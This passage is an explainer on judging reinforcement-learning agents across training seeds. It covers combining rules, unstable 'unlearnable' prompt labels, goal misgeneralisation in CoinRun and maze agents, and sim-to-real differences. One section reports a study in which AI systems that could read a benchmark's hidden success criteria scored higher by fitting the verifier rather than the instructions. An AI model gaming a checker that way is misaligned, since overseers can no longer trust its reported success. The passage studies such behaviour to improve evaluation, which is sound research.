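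Averaging scores across seeds estimates how well the next run will do, and counts a large failure as worse than a small one. Requiring a certain share of seeds to pass checks how often training produces an acceptable policy, regardless of how far the failed runs fell short. The required share suits someone who can test several policies and discard the bad ones. Someone who must use whatever policy the next run produces is better served by the average, provided that the harm from failure is proportional to the lost score.

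The same choice arises when a verdict covers several tasks. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ManiLadder*, sorted 112 simulated robot tasks into four levels of difficulty. In their main measure, a method attains a level if it succeeds at least half the time on at least 80% of the tasks in that level and in every easier one. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which wrote control programs for the robots, had higher average success rates on the three harder levels than two systems that learned from demonstrations. Yet it attained no level at all, because it failed on too many of the easiest tasks, while the other two attained the first. (It also had extra practice episodes, so the averages aren't a like-for-like comparison.)

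### One set of prompts, two ways of combining seeds

The choice of combining rule had a large effect in a dispute about language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers problems such as maths questions, and a program rewards correct answers. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, reported that the model hardly improves on some hard prompts even though it occasionally answers them correctly. They called these prompts unlearnable and attributed the problem to flaws in how the model represents them.

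Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, examined how stable that label is. They trained a small language model on 1,023 maths prompts under five seeds. They also sampled 128 answers per prompt from one fixed checkpoint, and found 292 prompts that it answered correctly at most 10% of the time. They then removed prompts that had earned no reward in training, since these gave the model nothing to learn from.

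The published rule removes a prompt if any one of the five runs records no reward for it, which leaves 74 of the 292 prompts. Removing a prompt only when all five runs record no reward leaves 228, and applying the rule to each seed separately leaves between 145 and 150. The number of prompts kept therefore depended far more on how the seeds were combined than on which seed was used. The difference between 228 and 74 is the 154 prompts, more than half of the total, that earned a reward in some runs but not in others.

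The published rule excluded 218 prompts, but the model answered 116 of them correctly at least once in the 128 samples, so those 116 were within its ability. A prompt may have earned no reward in one run only because the model had few attempts at it.

Chakma and colleagues then tested how much of the disagreement came from training. They measured the overlap between two sets of hard prompts as the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in either. With 32 samples per prompt, the overlap was 0.751 between different training seeds and 0.798 between two evaluations of a single checkpoint. Disagreement is one minus the overlap, so resampling one checkpoint reproduced about 81% (0.202/0.249) of the disagreement between seeds.

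The reason is the same as for the maze verdict. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the probability that the prompt counts as hard after N samples is

$$q_N(p) = \Pr\big(K \le \lfloor \tau N \rfloor\big), \qquad K \sim \text{Binomial}(N, p)$$

where K is the number of correct answers, τ is the threshold of 10%, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 32 samples, a prompt counts as hard if the model gets it right at most three times. One with a true success rate of 2% will almost always qualify, and one with 25% hardly ever will. At exactly 10%, it qualifies about 60% of the time, so two tests will often disagree. The stability of the whole set depends on how many prompts are near the threshold.

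Chakma and colleagues used this model to estimate how many samples a stable set needs. An overlap of 0.80 takes about 40 samples per prompt, and an overlap of 0.90 would take about 242. They made predictions for 40 and 64 samples before collecting the data, and both results fell within the predicted ranges. Rounding also matters at small sample sizes. A hard prompt may have at most one correct answer with either 10 or 19 samples, so the actual threshold drops from 10% to about 5%. The predicted overlap is slightly lower with 19 samples than with 10.

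Requiring a prompt to pass several small tests worked less well than using one large test. A single test of 128 samples gave an overlap of 0.877, while requiring the prompt to test as hard in each of four blocks of 32 gave 0.791. Both methods used the same number of samples and the same effective threshold. Requiring agreement across all five training seeds had a similar drawback. Of the prompts it selected, 97.6% were hard by the 128-sample test, but it found only 54% of the prompts that were hard by that test.

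Chakma and colleagues still accept part of the original finding. The "unlearnable" prompts improved at about a third of the rate of the prompts that Chen and colleagues had classed as learnable. When Chakma and colleagues trained models with two versions of the selection rule that removed very different amounts of usable data, the models' final accuracy differed by less than one point, a gap too small for the experiment to resolve. So an unstable label can undermine a claim about particular prompts even when it doesn't visibly harm training.

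Labels based on thresholds can also be very stable. Gao and colleagues assigned each robot task to a level according to the success rate of a reference policy, then collected new demonstrations and retrained under three seeds. Success rates moved by 5.67 points on average, but 96.4% of the tasks kept their level. The easiest level covers success rates from 60% to 100%, so a task at 85% can shift considerably without leaving it. Gao and colleagues had also adjusted every task beforehand until it fell within its intended range.

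### From prompts to agents

Some of the lesson from Chakma and colleagues' prompt labels also applies to acquisition verdicts, which describe runs. Both the labels and the verdicts come from comparing a noisy success rate with a fixed threshold, so prompts or runs near the threshold can be classified differently when the test is repeated. Both also depend on whether one failure is enough to exclude a prompt or run.

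The advice to pool evidence applies here only to repeated tests of the same checkpoint. These measure the same policy, so a researcher should add up the episodes and apply the threshold once. Different training seeds produce different policies, and the researcher also wants to know how those policies differ. Pooling the episodes of the five runs in the earlier example would give 0.78 and hide the run that scored 0.10.

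The 81% figure shouldn't be applied to agents either, because it depends on the model, the number of samples and how many prompts were near 10%. It is also a ratio of disagreements, whereas the 76% in the maze experiment is a share of variance.

### Designing a rule

A researcher should fix the rule for the verdict before seeing any results, because the same five scores can pass or fail depending on how they are combined. The rule should specify the threshold, the test levels, the number of tests during training, the number of runs that must succeed and how to treat runs that crash. Reveron-Fonseca wrote the seeds, the training budget and the number of re-evaluations into a plan file before the first run started, and the software would not continue if the plan changed.

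Researchers can use the frequent small tests during training to find a promising checkpoint, then judge it on a larger set of new episodes. This larger test takes very little compute for small agents. Suppose it has 300 episodes, each in a new maze, and a pass mark of 75%. A policy with a true success rate of 70% would pass about 3% of the time, compared with 60% under the rule that accepted any two consecutive passes in ten small tests. A policy with a true success rate of 80% would pass about 99% of the time.

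Even 300 test episodes are too few to distinguish a true success rate of 74% from one of 76%. For prompts near the boundary, Chakma and colleagues suggest reporting how uncertain the label is instead of forcing a choice. A rule for agents could likewise return "undecided" when the confidence interval for a run's success rate includes the threshold, and require more test episodes before counting the run as a pass or a fail.

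Whatever the verdict, the report should also give every run's success rate, the scores of the random and untrained policies, and the number of tests each run had a chance to pass. Readers can then apply the rule that suits them, whether they need one working policy or plan to retrain every month.

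## If every run succeeds, has the agent learned the intended task?

Suppose ten runs out of ten pass a strict rule, on unseen levels and far above chance. It is tempting to conclude that the agents learned the task their designers had in mind. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Every run succeeded.
2. Luck in training would rarely produce that result.
3. The only other explanation is that the agents learned the intended task.
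4. So the agents learned the intended task.

Ten successes in ten runs are good evidence that the result wasn't luck, since a procedure that works half the time would almost never succeed in all ten. But they do little to rule out other explanations, because every run used the same reward, training levels, network design and test. If these allow an agent to get a perfect score by using a shortcut, they allow it under every seed.

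Bayes' rule makes this precise. Compare the hypothesis that the procedure teaches agents the intended task (I) with the hypothesis that it teaches them a shortcut (S), and let q<sub>I</sub> and q<sub>S</sub> be the probability that a run succeeds under each. After n successes in n runs, the odds are

$$\frac{P(I \mid n \text{ successes})}{P(S \mid n \text{ successes})} = \frac{P(I)}{P(S)} \left( \frac{q_I}{q_S} \right)^n$$

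If the shortcut passes the test as reliably as the real skill, the last fraction is 1 and no number of successful runs changes the odds. Someone who is 70% sure that the maze agents learned to fetch balls, and otherwise suspects that they chase red things, should still be 70% sure after a hundred successful runs. Unbroken success can even be evidence against the agents having learned the intended task if the shortcut is easier to learn. If the probability of success is 90% for the real skill and 100% for the shortcut, ten successes in a row would lower the 70% to about 45%.

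### Levels that cannot separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define when a level gives an agent no reason to prefer the intended goal to a substitute. Let R be the true goal and R̃ a proxy goal, meaning one that mostly calls for the same behaviour in training. Write V<sup>R</sup>(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ when R sets the reward. The level is non-distinguishing if

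$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi; \theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi; \theta)$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best at pursuing the proxy on it is also best at pursuing the true goal. If the ball is always red and the key always green, every maze is non-distinguishing for the true goal "fetch the ball" and the proxy "fetch the red thing". An agent that perfectly pursues the red thing therefore loses no reward, whichever seed its run started from.

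A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to fix this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. Training that only gets within ε of the best possible return can therefore end with such a policy whenever α ≤ ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen, but they don't establish how often it does.

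Experiments show that an agent can learn a goal other than the intended one. In one experiment, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Agents given standard training kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of the training levels was enough to stop agents from heading for the dish instead of the cheese.

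Rare distinguishing levels are also easy to miss in a held-out test. If they make up 1% of generated mazes, a test of 64 new mazes has about a 53% chance of containing none.

### A memory advantage that was mostly a clock

A result can hold under nearly every seed and still be explained wrongly. Among the small maze agents, the LSTM, which has memory, beat the memory-free MLP on 29 of 30 seeds. Because the ball is often out of view, the obvious but wrong explanation is that the LSTM remembers what it has seen.

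But the two networks differed in other ways under every seed. The LSTM had 3.9 times as many trainable weights. It could also keep track of time, which is useful because the episode ends after 32 steps and the reward for success at step t is 1 − 0.9t/32.

Reveron-Fonseca separated these explanations by training more networks for longer, with new seeds. Some received a clock, an extra input that gives the current step. In others, the program reset the LSTM's state to zero before every step, which left the network the same size but without memory. The test used 64 mazes that had not appeared in any training run, with four attempts at each.

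| Network | Weights | Clock | Runs | Success on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11,367 | no | 20 | 95.0% |
| Wide MLP | 11,399 | yes | 20 | 91.7% |
| LSTM with erased state | 11,495 | yes | 10 | 91.5% |
| Small MLP | 2,951 | yes | 10 | 90.7% |
| MLP that sees its last four views | 11,381 | yes | 10 | 74.2% |
| LSTM with erased state | 11,367 | no | 20 | 67.0% |
| Wide MLP | 11,401 | no | 10 | 65.1% |
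| Small MLP | 2,919 | no | 10 | 61.9% |

Before these runs, Reveron-Fonseca had required the LSTM to lead the wide MLP that had a clock by at least 15 points. It led by 3.3, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6.0. The lead is probably real, but far smaller than the one that memory was supposed to explain.

Network size explains little of the LSTM's original lead over the small MLP. Widening the MLP without giving it a clock added 3.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, whereas adding a clock to the wide MLP added 26.6 points. On the ten seeds shared by these networks, the LSTM led the small MLP by 34 points. Width accounts for 9% of that gap and the clock for 78%. The remaining 13% comes from whatever else the LSTM does.

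Erasing the LSTM's state lowered the score by 28.0 points, and the score fell under all 20 seeds. Giving the erased network the time step raised its score by 24.1 points on the ten seeds tested. The LSTM does need to carry something from step to step, but a single number that contains nothing about the maze can provide most of the benefit. The drop under every seed is therefore not strong evidence that the agent remembers the maze.

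Reveron-Fonseca also tried to predict the time step from the LSTM's internal values using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict one quantity from such values. Its accuracy, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. The probe reached 0.84 on the trained LSTMs. It reached 0.52 on the same networks before training, because a recurrent state drifts as inputs accumulate and so roughly indicates how long the episode has lasted. Training improved the probe's predictions in 19 of 20 runs. The current view alone was useless for predicting the time step.

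The proposed explanation for why time matters involves the critic, which the algorithm trains alongside the policy to estimate how much reward the agent can still expect. For the same observation, that reward is much higher at step 3 than at step 30. A critic that can't distinguish the two steps has to average their values, which makes its feedback to the policy less accurate.

That account is plausible but not established. Both the policy and the critic could use the clock, so the benefit might come partly from better timing of actions, such as looking around first and walking later. Giving the time to the critic alone would help separate these possibilities, but Reveron-Fonseca didn't test that or a reward that ignores time. It is also not known whether the LSTM's last few points come from remembering the maze or from tracking time better.

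Showing that a clock is enough for other networks also doesn't prove that the LSTM relies on one. The LSTM might reach 95% partly by remembering walls and objects, while the networks with a clock do nearly as well using a different method. Altering the time signal inside a trained LSTM would test this more directly.

The controls undermined the claim about how the LSTM fetched the red ball, and therefore any prediction that depends on memory, such as good performance in mazes where the agent must recall something it saw long before. None of this suggests that the LSTM failed to learn to fetch the ball.

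### Running past the coin

Succeeding in every run of the platform game CoinRun doesn't show that an agent has learned to seek the coin. The coin is always at the far right, so a policy that ignores it and runs to the end gets the same score as one that looks for it.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, though they sometimes hit the coin by accident.

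Koch and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end of the level without the coin. Only the second kind of failure is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent coped with the level but went to the wrong place. They also trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and agents ran past it less often as that share rose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent the problem, while their own corner mazes needed a much larger share.

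Koch and colleagues don't give the number of training seeds. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and tested the best checkpoint from each run over 1,000 episodes. On average, these agents also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle.

An agent that ran right regardless of the coin would still bump into some coins, so a modest score doesn't show that it was looking for them. As a control, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their replication, and the agents' reward was nearly the same. When they trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, those agents found coins throughout the level.

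The original study and the replication used different algorithms and different networks, one without memory and one with it. Varying these as well as the seed didn't remove the shortcut, presumably because the coin was still at the end of every training level. If a researcher suspects that the levels allow a shortcut, the next experiment has to vary the levels.

### Collecting shields when the monsters have gone

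The shared condition can also be as inconspicuous as episode length. In Monster Gridworld, another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. A shield earns no reward, but if the agent has one when a monster attacks, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

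Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training, so "collect shields while there are monsters" and "always prefer shields" earned similar rewards. When Shah and colleagues tested these agents for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favouring shields over apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

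Here the agents had some of the relevant information in training, since apples gave them points and shields never did. The agents trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on long ones, but they didn't ignore apples. Their mistake was therefore a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no verdict on whether they had learned the intended goal would hide.

Shah and colleagues trained ten seeds for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight. The average is good evidence that short episodes cause the problem, but it can't show whether any individual run avoided it.

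### Which tests can separate the explanations?

Changing the suspected cue is the most direct test, and it works on a finished policy without retraining. But someone has to suspect the right cue first. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed during training, and that a designer can't anticipate all the ones that will matter later.

The change must also leave the agent able to act. In a separate 3D experiment, Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down and it got stuck, which gave no evidence about its goal. When they instead gave it a companion that visited targets in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the companion while losing points. Because the agent could still navigate, this result was evidence about its goal.

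An automated search can reduce reliance on human suspicion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a program to find levels where the current policy fell furthest short of the best possible return, then trained the agent on those levels more often. In the corner mazes, this prevented misgeneralisation when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. But the search can only find levels that its generator or editing tool can produce, so a search through mazes with red balls and green keys would never produce a red key. The search also needs a correct reward on the unusual levels it finds.

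A broader out-of-distribution test changes many things at once. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes where only one object, such as a red cross, gave a reward. They then took 24 objects, some with new colours or shapes, and tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs, with 100 episodes per pair.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to score each object, and these scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had never rewarded a choice between two objects, so this consistency came from what the agents had learned while being trained to reach a single object.

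In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Koch and colleagues found the opposite in their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem. So it isn't safe to predict from one experiment which feature another agent will follow, even when both agents learn from images of mazes.

An out-of-distribution test also can only distinguish between explanations that predict different behaviour in that test. Moving the coin ruled out "go to the coin", but left both "go to the end wall" and "keep moving right" possible. Koch and colleagues separated these with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and continued through it every time, so "keep moving right" was the better description.

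The same experiment shows a danger of relying on internal states. The critic's estimates were high near the end of the level, and across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. This agreed with the agent's behaviour. But the estimates peaked just before the wall, which suggests that the agent would stay there, when in fact the policy ran straight past that point.

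Other inspection methods also have problems. Koch and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but that doesn't rule out that the coin mattered too. The linear probe on the LSTM can show that information is present but not whether the policy uses it, and even the untrained networks contained a fair amount of information about time.

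Ablation tests more directly whether a policy uses a component, by removing it, but the result depends on when it is removed. Reveron-Fonseca erased the LSTM's state during both training and testing, so the network could learn to manage without memory. This measures what such a network can achieve rather than what the original policy relied on. Erasing the original policy's state only at test time would test whether that policy relied on memory, but it might fail only because it had never encountered such a state before.

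A matched baseline is only useful if it has been trained well. The MLP that took its last four views as input had a clock and some memory, yet it scored 17.5 points below the wide MLP, which had only the clock. A network can learn to ignore extra inputs, so the four-view MLP was probably harder to train. If it had been the only baseline with a clock, the LSTM's 21.8-point lead over it would have looked like proof that the LSTM was using memory.

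Finally, the test may reward something other than the intended task. In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that write programs to control simulated robots and improve a library of skills between attempts. In one version, the system that revised the library could read the benchmark's success criteria, while in the other it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded.

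On 16 tasks where the success criteria differed from the instructions, the version that could read the criteria succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the version that couldn't. When Huang and colleagues judged the same attempts by new criteria that checked only what was in the instructions, the rates were 45.0% and 47.2%, respectively. In one task, the original criteria required the robot to press a blue button exactly twice, which was not in the instructions.

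These systems weren't reinforcement learning agents trained under several seeds, and Huang and colleagues wrote the new criteria themselves. But a faulty test could mislead in the same way about any number of training runs, since every run would face the same hidden requirement. Researchers can also rejudge recorded episodes without training or running the agents again.

### Why the controls need repeated runs too

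All these tests compare policies or conditions, and a difference between two policies may come from their training seeds. For example, the LSTM outperformed the wide MLP with a clock under 12 of the 20 seeds and was level or behind under the other 8. With a single seed, the researcher might have concluded that memory was useless or that it added far more than 3.3 points.

Three seeds would not have been enough either. If the differences between pairs had varied as much as they did across the 20 seeds, the 95% interval would have extended about 14 points either side of the average, too wide to rule out the 15-point advantage that Reveron-Fonseca had required. The conclusion that a clock explains most of the gap depends on repeated runs as much as the evidence for the gap did.

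For their main analysis of maze agents choosing between pairs of objects, Brown and Young trained 108 agents, each on a different goal or sequence of two goals, so each training history has only one run. A hundred episodes per pair measure an agent's preference well, but another agent trained with the same history might prefer something else. Patterns that recur across dozens of histories are less likely to result from this variation between runs than a difference between two particular agents is.

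A single competent policy that ignores the coin refutes the claim that an agent that succeeds in ordinary CoinRun must have learned to seek the coin. Showing that a change to the training levels prevents this problem requires training many agents and testing each one with the coin moved.

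## Can runs with equal scores have learned different things?

They can if several solutions earn the same reward. Runs with different training seeds may then learn different solutions, and their scores won't distinguish them. The agents that ran past the coin mostly shared one shortcut, but in other experiments the shortcut varies from run to run.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary of the same research, describes a gap between the requirements people have in mind and those that training enforces. Any behaviour that training leaves open can depend on arbitrary details,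 such as the seed or the hardware.

Researchers repeated training with only the seed changed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, did almost equally well on ordinary photographs. On blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted photographs, their scores on some tests varied by orders of magnitude more. A network's score on one kind of corruption poorly predicted its score on another. Networks that detect eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than would be expected from their ordinary test scores.

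Those networks learned from labelled examples rather than rewards, but the same kind of test works for agents. It also shows whether choosing a different run could fix a problem or whether the training has to change.

### A hundred agents trained to reach a yellow line

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports the most thorough test of this in reinforcement learning, with over 1,000 trained maze agents. It builds on a later version of Koch and colleagues' maze experiment, in which agents trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They reliably chose the gem under several training seeds, as if they had learned the goal's colour and ignored its shape.

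That result was flawed because the program shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used 5×5 mazes without dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. This also cut the training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes per run on a graphics processor.

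In one experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line and tested on the same 1,000 unseen levels. The agents differed only in their training seed, which set both the initial weights and the training levels, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence and preference separately. They measured competence by average episode length (about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for random play) and preference by the share of episodes in which the agent reached one object before the other. An agent on its way to a line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

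With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference, though they navigated as well as before. With a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, and most remained competent. With a blue line, some agents lost their ability to navigate.

A researcher who used only the red line would have concluded that nearly all the runs had learned the same thing, but the green line revealed differences among the same 100 policies. Agreement between runs therefore shows only that they behave alike on the tests used.

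### The colour channel explanation

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward whichever it uses.

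A test might then show the agent a green line and a yellow gem on a black background. In the green channel, the green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while the gem has the wrong shape. In the red channel, only the gem is visible. An agent that relies on the green channel should go to the line, and one that relies on the red channel should go to the gem. The apparent choice between shape and colour would then come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

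The first mazes had textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly distributed among the channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why the red line had not divided the agents as the green line had. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between red and green lines, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, perhaps because they used both channels.

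If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because a red line is invisible in the green channel. In a linear regression across the 100 agents, one preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.56). This is good support for the explanation, but it leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

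Another result fits the explanation less well. A red line on a black background appears only in the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on it to agree. But when 100 such agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, even though the yellow line looks exactly like the training goal in the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this. The yellow line also appears in the green channel, which may have interfered, since the training goal never did.

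### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels and so allows more solutions. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Agent-439, named after its training seed, was the only highly competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random play when both lines had a single pure colour. Two others didn't prefer the white line from their training to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.

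Luck in testing can't explain Agent-439's preference, because a choice rate measured over 1,000 levels has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. But the researchers searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so it's not surprising that some agents stood out. The true frequency of this preference is also very uncertain, since one case in 512 runs gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92.

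Rare behaviours, like rare failures, are easy to miss when there are few runs. A behaviour that occurs in a share p of runs has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> of appearing at least once in n runs.

| Frequency of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 3 runs | In 10 runs | In 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 88% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 1 run in 10 | 27% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
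| 1 run in 100 | 3% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 run in 500 | 0.6% | 2% | 18% | 1,497 |

Ten runs would therefore miss a behaviour like Agent-439's about 98% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require roughly 1,500 runs, which would take about 1,000 GPU hours in the small mazes and 60,000 in the original ones. The researcher would also have to test the agents in mazes with both a white gem and a yellow line, because Agent-439's preference appears only in those mazes.

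Rare behaviours matter most to someone who retrains often, since each new policy is another chance to get one.

### Transfer to other simulators and to real robots

Two older studies found similar differences when they changed the physics instead of the objects. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained agents in one physics engine (the software that calculates how simulated bodies move) and tested them on the same task in another. They used 100 training seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and engine, and tested each policy 100 times. In the tasks below, the agent must balance a pole and can score at most 200. The figures are means and standard deviations across seeds.

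| Task and algorithm | Training engine | Score there | Test engine | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, soft actor-critic | MuJoCo | 199.5 ± 1.9 | PyBullet | 130.2 ± 30.6 |
| CartPole, proximal policy optimisation | ODE | 195.0 ± 9.5 | OpenAI Gym | 118.0 ± 66.2 |
| CartPole, proximal policy optimisation | PyBullet | 194.8 ± 12.8 | OpenAI Gym | 25.5 ± 9.8 |

The pendulum agents had almost identical scores in training, but their scores varied widely in the other engine. Scores also varied widely among the CartPole agents trained in ODE, another physics engine, while nearly all those trained in PyBullet did badly in Gym. More seeds would probably not have helped the PyBullet agents.

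Despite these differences, the agents may have learned the same goal. The score can't exceed 200, so an agent that barely keeps the pole up scores the same as one that could cope with much harder conditions. The second engine may simply have revealed how robust each agent was.

Wang, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer*, found that policies with similar scores used visibly different techniques. They trained the policies in simulation to make a three-fingered robot carry a cube along a path. One policy pinched the cube between two fingertips and supported it with the third, while another cradled it in the robot's forearms. In simulation they averaged −6,198 and −6,349, where 0 is perfect. On the real robot, the pinching policy averaged −11,489 and the cradling policy −14,207. With ten episodes per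 policy, this gap is only about twice its standard error, and the two runs may have differed in more than their seeds.

Wang and colleagues also compared three training seeds directly, before and after further training in simulations with randomised physics.

| Training seed | Simulation | Real robots | Simulation, after further training | Real robots, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
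| 0 | −5,447 | −11,129 | −5,825 | −8,922 |
| 123 | −6,376 | −9,417 | −6,253 | −7,030 |
| 200 | −7,277 | −15,045 | −6,147 | −8,535 |

The policy from seed 0 was the best in simulation but came second on the real robots. After further training, it was still the best in simulation but came last on the real robots, although the gap between it and seed 200 was small enough that it could have been luck. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original policy from seed 0 had overfitted to the simulator. That is plausible, but three seeds are too few to establish a pattern. Even if simulated and real performance were unrelated, the best seed in simulation would fail to come first on the real robots two times out of three.

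Luck in testing probably doesn't explain the original gap between seeds 0 and 123. Each policy made 45 attempts on the real robots, and the gap is more than three times the standard error calculated from those attempts. Smaller robot tests can be much less reliable. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a robot arm learned from demonstrations rather than rewards. Retesting the same checkpoint on the same ten placements changed the number of successes by 2.0 on average. One policy succeeded 7 times out of 10, then twice when tested again six days later.

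### How much can training history predict?

Brown and Young found that they could predict much of an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar mazes from what it had trained on. Their main analysis covered 108 agents, and they trained another 190 with a second object in the maze that earned no reward.

Their model gives every object a value based on its colour and shape. An agent that can reach object a, object b or neither chooses a with probability

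$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

where v<sub>a</sub> and v<sub>b</sub> are the objects' values and the 1 represents reaching neither. The model simulates training by raising the value of the goal object, which also changes the values of other objects according to how similar they are to the goal. If the agent then trains on a second goal, the simulation continues from the values left by the first, so an early goal can still affect the agent's later choices.

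The model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Most of these parameters determine how similar the different colours and shapes are. With the published values, the model predicts that an agent trained on a red cross, given a choice between a blue cross and a red ring, would reach the blue cross in about 58% of episodes, the red ring in 9% and neither in 33%.

Brown and Young measured the error of the predictions with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. Treating the three outcomes as equally likely gave an error of 0.368. Their model gave 0.153 on training histories not used to fit it. Fitting a separate value for every object to each agent's own choices gave 0.092, the lowest error possible for a model of this form. Predicting from the training history alone therefore achieved about 78% of the possible improvement over guessing.

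The model has no information about seeds, so the seed is unlikely to account for most of the differences between these agents. But the remaining 22% may include effects of the training history that the model doesn't capture, so it doesn't measure the seed's effect.

To measure the seed's effect, the experiment would need several runs with the same training history. Brown and Young used a single random seed for each agent. They report 190 distinct training histories, which probably counts only the 190 agents they added, in which case each history has one run. If the figure covers all 298 agents, some of them shared a history.

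Many of the agents also share a first stage of training, because Brown and Young made the 96 two-goal agents in the main analysis by copying the 12 one-goal agents and training the copies further. A chance oddity in one of the 12 could persist in its eight copies and look like an effect of the first goal. It could also make predictions for held-out histories look too good, because a held-out agent may share its first stage with agents used to fit the model.

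Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for average effects, such as how much shape matters compared with colour, but the combinations don't show how much two agents with the same history would differ. Training agents on each of the 12 single-goal histories with ten seeds would show this in 120 runs, only slightly more than the main analysis.

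These results are consistent with those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek. An agent trained to reach a blue ring will have different preferences from one trained to reach a red cross, so training history explains a lot of the differences among such agents. The 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line all had the same kind of training, so any real differences between them came from the seed.

### Measuring agreement between runs

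To find out whether runs have learned the same thing, researchers need to compare what the policies do in out-of-distribution tests as well as their scores. Suppose there are T such tests, each with two objects, and p<sub>i</sub>(t) is the share of episodes in test t in which policy i reaches the first object before the second. A simple measure of the disagreement between policies i and j is

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left| p_i(t) - p_j(t) \right|$$

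If one agent goes to the green line in 80% of episodes and another in 20%, D is 0.6 for that test, even if both solve every training maze. All the policies should be tested on the same levels. Only disagreement larger than the evaluation noise is evidence that the policies differ.

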